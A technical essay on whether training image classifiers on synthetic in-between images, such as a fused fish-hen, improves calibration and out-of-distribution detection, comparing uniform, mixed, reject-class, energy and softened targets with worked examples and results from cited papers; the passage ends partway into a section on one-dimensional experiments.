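# Training image classifiers on synthetic in-between images for robustness and calibrated confidence

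## Negative images and the problem they are meant to solve

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it by feeding a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network's internal weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier trained for the ImageNet challenge, a standard test built on a large public collection of photographs, has a thousand classes, such as "tench" and "hen". It will assign even a picture of a galaxy or television static to one of those classes, often with high confidence.

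One proposed remedy is to also train on negative images, which the classifier should not assign confidently to any class it knows. Researchers can collect these from other datasets or synthesise them. An obvious kind to synthesise is the in-between image, which has features of two or more known classes. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues produced one in *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by fusing a fish with a hen. They suggested that such images could help to train better classifiers, but did not test this. Research on outlier training, image mixing, calibration and adversarial attacks is relevant, though much of it addresses a somewhat different question, and papers use "confidence", "boundary" and "robust" in different senses.

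### Why the classifier must choose

In the usual design, which *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) sets out in a diagram, an image passes through a deep network that condenses it into a list of features. A final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

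Here z_i is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all K known classes, so the probabilities add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a toy classifier has only three classes, fish, hen and cat, and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the classifier predicts "fish" with confidence 0.867. If every logit were 10 lower, as might happen with an image that offers hardly any evidence for any class, the confidence would still be 0.867, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor and the factor cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its output doesn't reflect the overall level of evidence.

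*Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) criticizes softmax for measuring how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, so that the region assigned to each class extends far beyond any training image. *Opening Deep Neural Networks with Generative Models* (2021) illustrates the same problem with a map. A closed-set method divides the entire map among the known classes, whereas an open-set method gives each class a limited region and leaves the rest unassigned. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) blamed the closed-set design for fooling images, which mean nothing to a person but which a network classifies with high confidence. They added a layer that estimates the probability of an unknown class.

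The exponential makes the problem worse by turning a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. A ten-class softmax gives its lowest possible confidence, 10%, only when all ten logits are equal. Ordinary training includes no meaningless images, so nothing in it pushes the logits of such images towards equality.

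### Calibration and detection

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of a well-calibrated classifier's predictions with confidence 0.7 should be right. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

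The usual summary figure for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The standard method, described by Penso (2025) in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and sorts predictions into them by confidence. Each bin's error is the absolute gap between its average confidence and its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

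Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.05. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. Comparing its average confidence over all 100 predictions (0.83) with its overall accuracy (0.84) would not reveal either fault.

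A classifier with no galaxy class mislabels every galaxy, so any confidence it has in those labels is overconfidence. ECE does not measure this, because it is normally computed on test images of the known classes. A training method can therefore lower ECE without reducing the classifier's overconfidence on galaxies.

Researchers study that problem with a second family of measures. They call images from the same source as the labelled training data in-distribution (ID) and images from another source out-of-distribution (OOD). Here OOD mostly means images of classes the classifier never learned. A detector scores each image and accepts as ID those that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, called maximum softmax probability (MSP) in this role.

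AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50%. If three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.5, the ID image scores higher in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, for an AUROC of 83%.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of ID images pass, and measures the share of OOD images that also pass. If 300 out of 1,000 OOD images pass, FPR95 is 30%. Lower values are better.

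Papers differ in which class they treat as positive when computing it. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the definition just given. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the outliers and report the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection, also treat OOD images as the positive class. Both versions reward good detection, but they measure the trade-off at different points, so their values are not interchangeable. Swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

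A classifier can be badly calibrated and still detect unfamiliar inputs well. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the average confidence on noise was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Yet MSP separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits usually scored even higher. An improvement in calibration or detection is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in the other.

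The difficulty of detecting unknown images depends heavily on what they look like. The OpenOOD benchmark separates near-OOD images, which closely resemble the known classes, from far-OOD images, which plainly differ. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, the near group is other photographs of objects, and the far group is digits, textures and scenery. Zhang and colleagues could find no clean division by meaning for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The intuitive case for making in-between images is that they are built from parts of known classes, so they should be better practice for the near group than static would be.

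### How the fish-hen came about

Addepalli and colleagues wanted to visualise which features a trained network relies on for each class, without access to its training photographs. They started from the class impression, a technique from *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri and colleagues, 2018). Mopuri and colleagues were designing an attack on classifiers, and had generated ten synthetic images for each of the thousand ImageNet classes to stand in for missing data.

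Making a class impression reverses the usual training process by keeping the network's weights fixed and changing the image. Addepalli and colleagues took VGG-F, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and started from an average image with random noise added to every pixel. They then used gradient ascent to raise the logit of the chosen class, working out at each step how a small change in each pixel would affect the logit and adjusting all the pixels in the direction that raised it. After each step they applied a random rotation, rescaling, colour shift or crop, so that the object forming in the image would stay recognisable under such changes, as an object in a photograph does.

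Left alone, the procedure gives coarse pictures without the smoothness of a photograph. To correct this they subtracted a smoothness penalty, the total variation, from the quantity to be maximised:

L_c(I) − λ Σ ( |I_{i+1,j} − I_{i,j}| + |I_{i,j+1} − I_{i,j}| )

L_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and the sum adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Speckle increases this penalty a lot but barely raises the logit. An edge can raise the logit enough to outweigh the penalty it adds, which is why the eye of the synthetic tench became clearer when the penalty was added, whereas a simple blur would have smeared it.

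A second fault was that the optimiser repeated the object. It can raise the logit for "Madagascar cat" by making one cat more convincing or by adding more cats, and it did both. The image held two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. So Addepalli and colleagues gave every pixel its own learning rate. The gradient already measures how strongly each pixel affects the class score, a quantity known as saliency. They accumulated the gradients from step to step, gave the newest one a weight that rose over the first 150 steps, and scaled the result into a map of learning rates, so that pixels with more effect on the class score changed faster.

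To get a single object, they ran this for 500 steps, found the circular patch with the highest learning rates, and developed the image again outwards from that patch. A mask confined the changes to a circle whose radius grew from 1 to 150 pixels over 150 steps, while the smoothness penalty faded out the surroundings.

This last technique produces the fusion. The first class grows around a single pixel for a few steps, then the second class grows from a different region for a few more. The two objects merge, so a fish and a hen become one creature with features of both.

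Addepalli and colleagues write that such images do not belong confidently to either class, since each half contains features that count against the other. This is plausible, but they report no softmax values to support it, and the procedure does not guarantee it. Every step raises some logit, and none is meant to lower confidence, so the result depends on when the procedure stops. If the fish and hen logits end up equal and far above the rest, each class gets a probability of about 0.5. If the hen logit ends up three units above the fish logit, the network classifies the image as a hen with a probability of about 0.95.

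In its last sentence, the paper names three uses for these images: training robust classifiers, improving a classifier's confidence predictions, and developing a reject option for out-of-distribution samples. It shows that such images can be made from a trained classifier alone, but it tests none of these uses. It does not retrain a classifier on the fused images, measure calibration or reject any samples.

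### Ambiguous, or neither

The reject option, which lets a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong, dates back to at least 1970. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region, for instance because the classes overlap there, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. In-between images span both categories, and treating them as one kind of thing causes a good deal of confusion.

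A scrawled digit may be a 4 or a 9. The writer meant one of them, but a careful reader cannot tell which, so "half 4, half 9" accurately describes the evidence. The fish-hen, however, belongs to neither class, and a classifier without a "neither" option can at best report low confidence. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its correct label, and as invalid if no class does.

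A low maximum probability does not show whether an input is ambiguous or unknown. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a threshold rule that rejects any input whose largest class probability is below a cut-off, whatever the reason. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) surveyed recent papers that used confidence or entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) to detect unknown inputs, and found that none had examined whether ambiguous inputs were confounding the score. To demonstrate the problem, they built a set of 60,000 ambiguous training digits and mixed it with the ordinary ones.

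Weiss and colleagues measured how much the difference matters by comparing 16 warning scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. For the digit classifier, softmax entropy separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but its AUROC was only 0.79 on invalid inputs, in this case pictures of clothes. A score based on how far the network's internal activations lay from those of the training images did the reverse, with 0.98 on the clothes and 0.31 on the ambiguous digits, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The contrast was sharper because the training data included ambiguous digits, so the second score did not mark them as unusual. Even so, improving softmax confidence on ambiguous images does not show that a method can recognise invalid ones, such as a fish-hen.

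A classifier can give a split output on an image that is not ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues inspected the 300 MNIST test digits with the highest entropy under an ordinary classifier and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were invalid, and some were clear digits that the network was still uncertain about. Ambiguity depends on the image and the task, not on where a particular network's answer changes. A generator guided by a classifier's own outputs, as in the fusion procedure, may therefore produce images that lie between classes for VGG-F but not for a person or another network.

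The kind of in-between image produced also depends on the pair of classes. Fours and nines can look alike, but most clothing classes do not. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that, for Fashion-MNIST, their generator mostly produced overlays of two items that could hardly occur in the real world. ImageNet's fish and hens are even less alike than most clothing classes.

### Two boundaries

Papers on negative images often claim sharper or tighter decision boundaries. This can refer to the class boundary, which separates one known class from another (such as fish from hen), or the outer boundary, which separates the known classes from everything else. Training a classifier to have low confidence on images between classes has opposite effects on the two boundaries.

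A two-class classifier might be tested on a straight path from a typical fish photograph at position 0 to a typical hen photograph at position 1, with a hen logit that exceeds its fish logit by 20 × (position − 0.5). It classifies the image as a fish with confidence 0.998 at position 0.2, 0.98 at 0.3 and 0.88 at 0.4. Confidence falls below 0.9 only between about 0.39 and 0.61, so the class boundary is sharp, but there is no outer boundary anywhere on the path.

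If the classifier is also trained to give both classes equal probability on negative images covering positions 0.3 to 0.7, and training succeeds, its output flattens to 0.5 across that stretch. The class boundary widens from a narrow strip to a broad plateau. But the classifier must still assign a confidence close to 1 to real fish photographs near position 0.2. Between positions 0.2 and 0.3, its output previously fell only from 0.998 to 0.98, and now it must fall from nearly 1 to 0.5. This steeper drop creates an outer boundary at the edge of the fish region.

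Whether this is an improvement depends on which images lie in the middle. If they belong to neither class, low confidence is correct and the plateau does no harm. If they include unusual but real fish, the training lowers the classifier's confidence in correct answers. Weiss and colleagues argue that a good class boundary should run through the truly ambiguous images, and that any clear image between the two classes is a misclassification that more labelled data could correct. Labelling that image as a negative would discard the information needed to correct it.

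Images along the path also mark only a small part of the fish region's outer boundary, the side facing the hens. Cars and patches of gravel lie in other directions, so low confidence on them would have to come from generalisation.

### Robust to what

"Robust" is the least precise term in the 2020 proposal. It may mean that a classifier does not confidently name a class when it meets an unknown one. It may also refer to how the classifier handles adversarial changes, which are small alterations an attacker computes to cause a wrong answer, or corruptions such as blur, noise or snow. A classifier should withhold confidence on an unknown animal, but Zhang and colleagues write that it should still recognise a blurry dog image as a dog. An adversarially altered image of a dog also still shows a dog, but a detector that flags it for inspection has arguably done its job, and Hendrickx and colleagues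 list adversarial examples among the grounds for novelty rejection. Refusing to classify such an image can therefore count as a success in a paper on detection and as an error in a paper on classification under attack.

Checking for low confidence gives little protection against an adversary. On adversarial images, the best plain softmax scores that Weiss and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 0.79 for digits and only 0.61 for clothes. They note that even these results depend on attacks that stop as soon as the predicted class changes, when its probability is still modest. An attacker who continues can push the wrong class's probability close to 100%, and a confidence check then misses the attack.

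Corrupted images raise a different problem, because a classifier should still recognize a known class when the image is degraded. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which the ECE of several methods rose as the test images became more heavily corrupted, so confidence became less reliable as mistakes became more frequent. A classifier that learned to lower its confidence on any unusual image might handle unknown classes well but also reject many blurry images of dogs. When Zhang and colleagues required detectors to accept altered images of known classes and still reject unknown ones, the combined task was considerably harder than the standard one for every method they tried.

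## What the classifier is trained to answer on a negative image

A photograph of a hen comes with a label. A fish-hen does not, so anyone who adds one to the training set must decide what the classifier should output for it. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a target. For labelled photographs the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

H(t, p) = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

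Here t_k is the target probability for class k and p_k is the softmax probability. The target for a hen photograph is 1 for "hen" and 0 for every other class, which reduces the loss to −log p_hen. Researchers have tried several targets for negative images, which differ mainly in how much they reflect the image's resemblance to a hen.

### The possible targets

The commonest choice is the uniform target, which gives every known class the probability 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues used it in outlier exposure (OE), which trains on labelled images and auxiliary outliers together and minimises

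average of H(label, p) over labelled images + λ × average of H(u, p) over outliers

where u = (1/K, …, 1/K) and λ sets the weight of the outliers (0.5 in their image experiments). Many papers write the second term as KL(u‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the output to the uniform distribution. It differs from H(u, p) only by the constant log K, so training is the same. If some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target, though equal shares worked well enough on their data. The uniform target is still standard: Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it as the typical OE loss.

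On ImageNet, a uniform target for the fish-hen assigns a probability of 0.001 to each class. For the scrawled digit that may be a 4 or a 9, it assigns 0.1 to each digit, which teaches the classifier to ignore clear evidence against the other eight. Li, Jia and Jing (2020) used the same target in *Negative-Aware Training* and recognized this problem. They advise against using leopards as negatives for a cat classifier if the developer wants its output to show that leopards resemble cats. By that rule, the fish-hen is a suitable negative only if nobody wants the output to show what it resembles.

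A mixed label records how much the image resembles each class. Mixup, the best-known version, takes a weighted average of two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels with the same weights, so an image that is 70% fish and 30% hen gets the label (0.7, 0.3). A half-and-half label suits the scrawled digit but not the fish-hen, which is neither animal. It also trains the classifier to give 0.5 confidence, which in a thousand-class problem may be high enough for a detector to accept the image.

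A reject class is an extra output, number K+1, for "none of the known classes". The loss on a negative image is −log p_{K+1}. The reject class is the right label for the fish-hen but not for the image between a 4 and a 9, which is certainly a digit. If that image stays in the labelled data, however, the classifier can split its probability between 4 and 9 and give the reject class almost none.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, avoid class probabilities altogether. They compute an energy from the logits:

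E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give an energy of −4.14, and lowering all three by 10 raises it to 5.86. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Their loss adds max(0, E − m_in)² for each labelled image and max(0, m_out − E)² for each outlier, with m_in below m_out. These terms push the energy of labelled images below m_in and that of outliers above m_out, and are zero for images already on the correct side of their margin. A classifier trained with a fish-hen as an outlier can still rank "fish" and "hen" highest for that image, provided that the logits are low overall.

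The last option takes the classifier's own output and softens it with a temperature T greater than 1:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

As T grows, q approaches the uniform distribution. At moderate values of T, q keeps the classes in the classifier's original order. This works for an ambiguous digit if the classifier already ranks 4 and 9 highest. But if it assigns 95% probability to "hen" for the fish-hen image, q still ranks "hen" first.

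Some methods act on the network's internal features instead. Shen and colleagues fit one low-dimensional subspace to the features of labelled images and another to those of outliers, then score a new image by which subspace reconstructs it better. This method doesn't require a class target for the negative image.

### One training step

Suppose a classifier with the classes fish, hen and truck is given a fish-hen image and outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the output minus the target. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a negative entry in this table means the logit rises.

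| Target | Fish | Hen | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.57 | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Half fish, half hen | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| Own output softened at T = 2 | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

The uniform target raises "truck" the most because the truck probability is furthest below one third, even though nothing in the picture looks like a truck. The mixed label raises "hen" and slightly lowers "truck". Softening at temperature 2 gives the target (0.69, 0.21, 0.10), which moves every logit in the same direction as the uniform target but by less, and raises "hen" more than "truck".

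If a reject class starts with a probability of 0.02 and the three known classes keep their proportions, the gradient is about (0.88, 0.08, 0.02) on the known logits and −0.98 on the reject logit. Training therefore raises the reject logit steeply and lowers the fish logit. The energy loss also lowers the known logits in proportion to their probabilities, until the energy reaches its margin, so neither loss raises the truck logit.

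The softened target changes whenever the output changes. If T stays fixed above 1, the gradient vanishes only when all the logits are equal, so enough steps on the fish-hen alone would make the output uniform. In real training, the labelled images counteract this and training stops before the output becomes uniform, but the softened target is still a gentler pull towards the uniform distribution.

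### When the targets give the same detector

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what an ideal classifier, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, would output under several of these losses. The output depends on only two quantities: P(in|x), the probability that image x came from the labelled data rather than the training outliers, and P(k|x, in), the probability that x belongs to class k if it did.

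With a reject class, the ideal classifier gives known class k the probability P(in|x) × P(k|x, in) and the reject class the remaining 1 − P(in|x). With the OE loss, it outputs

p_k = P(in|x) × P(k|x, in) + (1 − P(in|x)) / K

If an image could have come from either the in-distribution data or the negative images, its target is sometimes a class label and sometimes the uniform distribution. The best single output is the average of these targets, weighted by the probability of each source. With the energy loss, the energy changes linearly from m_out to m_in as P(in|x) rises from 0 to 1, while the softmax output stays the same as an ordinary classifier's.

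Under the OE formula, negatives close to real photographs also limit how confident the classifier can be on those photographs. If fish-hens are as dense as real hens in some region of image space and λ is 0.5, then P(in|x) is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A thousand-class classifier can then be at most about 67% confident there, even if every labelled image in that region is a hen. In-between images are more likely to cause this than random pictures from the web.

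Detection metrics such as AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the reject-class probability and the energy rank images in the same order as a binary classifier trained to tell labelled images from outliers. All three depend only on P(in|x), whereas OE's confidence score also falls when the classifier gives similar probabilities to several known classes.

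With ten classes, an image that is certainly a digit but equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 has P(in|x) = 1 and an OE confidence of 0.5. An image that has even odds of being an outlier, but is certainly a 4 if it is a digit, has P(in|x) = 0.5 and an OE confidence of 0.55. A detector based on OE confidence would therefore reject the ambiguous digit before the possible outlier, while one based on a reject class would do the opposite.

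Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more extreme example, a hypothetical classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best answer for a photograph of that side is a probability of 1/K for each of the K countries. If the outliers are poker chips with a uniform target, the best answer for a chip is also 1/K for each country, so OE confidence can't separate these photographs from chips, but a reject class can. The same problem arises in a classifier with only two classes, fish and hen, because "half fish, half hen" and "uniform" are the same target.

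They then trained networks with the different losses on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages pictures as outliers. The table gives FPR95 in percent, first averaged over seven test sets, then for one near-OOD test that uses CIFAR-100 photographs.

| Training and score | Average | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 53.0 | 60.4 |
| OE, confidence | 15.2 | 54.1 |
| Reject class, reject probability | 18.8 | 72.0 |
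| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 16.5 | 55.2 |
| Energy loss, energy | 18.6 | 65.6 |

The differences between the outlier methods are small on average compared with the gain from using outliers at all, but not on the near-OOD test. On that test, the scores that ideally depend only on P(in|x) did worse than a classifier that had seen no outliers, presumably because OpenImages taught the network little about recognizing CIFAR-100 photographs as out-of-distribution. Scoring images instead by the same reject-class network's largest known-class probability lowered FPR95 from 72.0% to 55.2%. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, no outlier method beat the ordinary classifier's 80.6%.

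Liu and colleagues found the energy loss clearly better than OE, with an average FPR95 of 3.3% against 8.5% on six test sets. They used different outliers from Bitterwolf and colleagues, and fine-tuned both models for ten epochs (passes through the training data). Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned the energy model for ten epochs but gave OE a full training run of a hundred, so their table may be unfair to the energy loss. I would not read much into the order of the two methods.

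The equivalences also assume an ideal classifier, and real networks fall well short of that. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the yes-or-no classifier as a separate network, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 23.5%. When it shared its internal layers with the ordinary classifier, the average fell to 19.6%, although the ideal answer is the same in both cases. The choice of target can therefore still matter, because it can affect which features the network learns.

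### The case for a reject class

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, argue for the reject class partly because it is convenient, needing only one more output and the usual cross-entropy, with no λ to tune. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 outliers from a large set of web images and compared the result with published OE scores for the same architecture. FPR95, here with the OOD images as the positive class, fell from OE's 17.3% to 0.2% on photographs of places and from 4.8% to 2.0% on house numbers. The gains were less consistent with CIFAR-100 as the known data. FPR95 on random noise was 13.3%, slightly worse than OE's 12.1%, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points.

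Earlier reports were much less favourable. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject option less competitive than OE with ordinary outputs. Li and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped to 91% with an extra class for negatives, compared with 95.0% for the uniform target and 95.5% without negatives. They attribute the drop to overfitting caused by an oversized extra class. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the outliers as much weight as all ten known classes together and still got 95.2%, the same as their ordinary classifier. Their results also suggest that the verdicts on detection differ because a reject class's performance depends on which probability serves as the score and how close the test images are to the known classes. Thulasidasan and colleagues used the reject probability and did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100,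 where that score is weak.

A more principled objection is that the final layer computes the reject logit from a single set of weights, so the network has to move every kind of negative into one region of its feature space. Galaxies, static and fish-hen blends have little in common, and an unfamiliar image may fall outside that region. Thulasidasan and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory but find that the method works well in practice. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) offers some support for the method, even though it proposes rival losses. In its tests on a ResNet-18 network, a background class did better at very low false-positive rates than a loss that pushes unknown images towards uniform outputs. A scaled version of a second loss, which also shrinks the features of unknown images, did better than both.

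Adding a reject class need not make a classifier much worse on the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend two methods as the safest choices when the test images are not known in advance. One is a classifier with a reject class, and the other is a network with a separate yes-or-no output. Both are scored by the largest known-class probability. With in-between images, however, a reject class risks mislabelling. The reject label means that an image definitely belongs to no known class, which is false if the generator has produced an odd but recognisable hen.

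### Softened targets and the school bus

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that uniform targets make a classifier lose the relations between classes, which they call over-softening. In their example, a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks trains on school buses as outliers. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but after training with uniform targets, school buses were closer to cats than to trucks in their plot of the network's features. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), uses the classifier's own softened output as the target and learns the temperature during training.

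The loss on outliers has two parts:

D(softmax(z/T), u) + D(softmax(z), softmax(z/T))

D measures the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. A higher temperature brings the softened output closer to uniform, which reduces the first part of the sum, but takes it further from the actual output, which increases the second. In joint training, the network's weights and T change together to lower the whole sum, so the loss still pushes the network's output directly towards uniform. In alternating training, T changes first and the network then learns from the resulting fixed target. Wan and colleagues keep T between 1 and 10. It settled between 1.5 and 2 from every starting value they tried, then fell slowly towards the end, though the starting value still affected the final performance. They discard T after training, so AOE adds no overhead at test time.

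Their theoretical argument begins with the separation margin Δ, defined as the average score on ID images minus the average score on outliers. The proof uses MSP as the score. The argument then turns on the gap between the two largest logits. If μ_i is the average gap on ID images, and μ_o and v_o² are the mean and variance of the gap on outliers, their bound is

Δ ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−μ_i)) − g − g(1 − g)v_o²/2 + R, where g = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−μ_o))

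and R collects everything that the approximation leaves out. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: shrinking the gap on outliers helps at first, but shrinking it too much reduces the margin.

The formula doesn't support that reading. The proof assumes that μ_o is at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. Within that range, both subtracted terms shrink as μ_o falls. With ten classes and a variance of 1, they add up to 0.57 at a gap of 2, 0.32 at a gap of 1 and 0.15 at a gap of 0. (If every outlier had a gap of 0, the variance would also be 0, and the terms would add up to 0.10.) So for a given μ_i, ignoring R, the bound is highest when training fully achieves the uniform target. This is expected, because a uniform output gives the lowest possible MSP, 1/K.

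The result is also only an upper bound on the margin, and lowering that bound would not show that the margin itself is lower. In addition, the proof replaces one term in a lower bound with a larger one and moves the difference into R, which it does not bound.

A second theorem, which compares single training steps, is better supported. It shows that a softened target shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than a uniform target does. In the fish, hen and truck example, the fish–hen gap starts at 2.42, and one step with learning rate 1 reduces it by 0.82 with the uniform target and by 0.34 with the softened one. This gentler training would be an advantage if it did less damage to the features of labelled images or generalised better to new outliers, but the theorem doesn't address either possibility. An appendix derives a best finite temperature by comparing the softened target with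 the "true" relations between an outlier and the known classes. It defines those relations as the network's own output plus a little noise, which assumes that the network already represents them correctly.

### What random labels did

The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with outliers from Tiny ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the known classes nor the test sets. They also tried labels with no information about resemblance, either a single random class or random probabilities. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

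| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (OE) | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 |
| Random single class | 20.5 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 51.2 |
| Random spread | 19.2 | 14.0 | 30.4 | 50.2 |
| Own output, T fixed at 4.5 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
| AOE, joint training | 17.4 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 46.1 |

AOE beat uniform targets in every column. It also beat them on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, by 1.7 points on near-OOD images and 2.1 on far-OOD ones. Some gains in the abstract are slightly larger, including 9.11 points for CIFAR-100 far-OOD, because it takes the better of the joint and alternating versions for each result. Adding AOE to three other outlier methods also lowered their average FPR95.

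The large CIFAR-100 gain depends on the test set and the network. It is an average over four test sets, and about three quarters of it comes from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%. On the other three, the improvement was between 1.6 and 3.8 points. The far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 was 1.3 points with a WideResNet and 2.1 with a DenseNet. House numbers do not resemble any particular CIFAR-100 class, so one would not expect a method that preserves resemblance to help most there. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which do resemble some of the known classes, the gain was 1.4 points.

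Random single-class labels came close to uniform ones in three of the four columns, which is expected if each outlier gets a new random class every time it appears. A school bus might be labeled a frog once and a ship the next time, but the average target is uniform, so the average gradient is exactly that of OE. Individual steps are noisier, but the noise averages to zero.

The far-OOD results on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain by over-softening. Random single classes improved on uniform targets by 3.6 points, and random spreads improved on them by 4.6, more than half of AOE's 8.7-point gain. Neither kind of random label could have preserved the relation between a school bus and a truck. Some of the gain may therefore come from noise in the targets, or from chance, since the standard deviations for these results ranged from about two to four points. The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory better,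 since random labels did worse than uniform ones on far-OOD images while AOE did better.

The tests with fixed temperatures are also inconclusive. Wan and colleagues tried 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, but nothing between 1.5 and 2, where the learned temperature settles, so a fixed temperature of 1.75 might do just as well. They also don't report a direct test of the theory, which would keep the probabilities in each softened target but shuffle which class gets which, so that only the resemblance was lost. For now, AOE looks like a modest improvement on OE, and the explanation for that improvement remains unproven.

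Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when outliers barely resemble the known classes, because the softened output is then nearly uniform already. They show that AOE's target for an apron is almost flat, while its target for a school bus puts more probability on "truck". The fish-hen strongly resembles two known classes, so the choice between a uniform and a softened target should matter more for it than for most outliers. But that resemblance also makes the classifier overconfident, and a target that keeps "hen" as the leading class may preserve part of the fault.

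## Theory and two-dimensional experiments

Training on a fish-hen mostly changes the classifier's output for similar images, whatever target the fish-hen is given. The 2020 proposal depends on the effect spreading further, so that a classifier trained to have low confidence on images between its classes also has low confidence on unrelated images, such as galaxies and gravel. Nobody can check this for every possible image, so researchers have studied classifiers whose input is only one or two numbers, where a plot can show the output for every input.

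### A negative at the midpoint

A simple example is a classifier with one numeric input, x, and two classes, one at x = −1 and the other at x = +1. It gives class +1 the probability σ(wx), where w is its only weight and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the two-class form of softmax. With w = 5, its confidence is 0.993 at both points.

Adding a negative at 0 with a uniform target has no effect on the classifier, which already outputs 0.5 there for any w. The gradient of the negative's loss with respect to w is (σ(wx) − 0.5) × x, and both factors are zero at x = 0. At x = 10, far outside the data, the confidence is still σ(50), which differs from 1 by about 2 × 10^−22.

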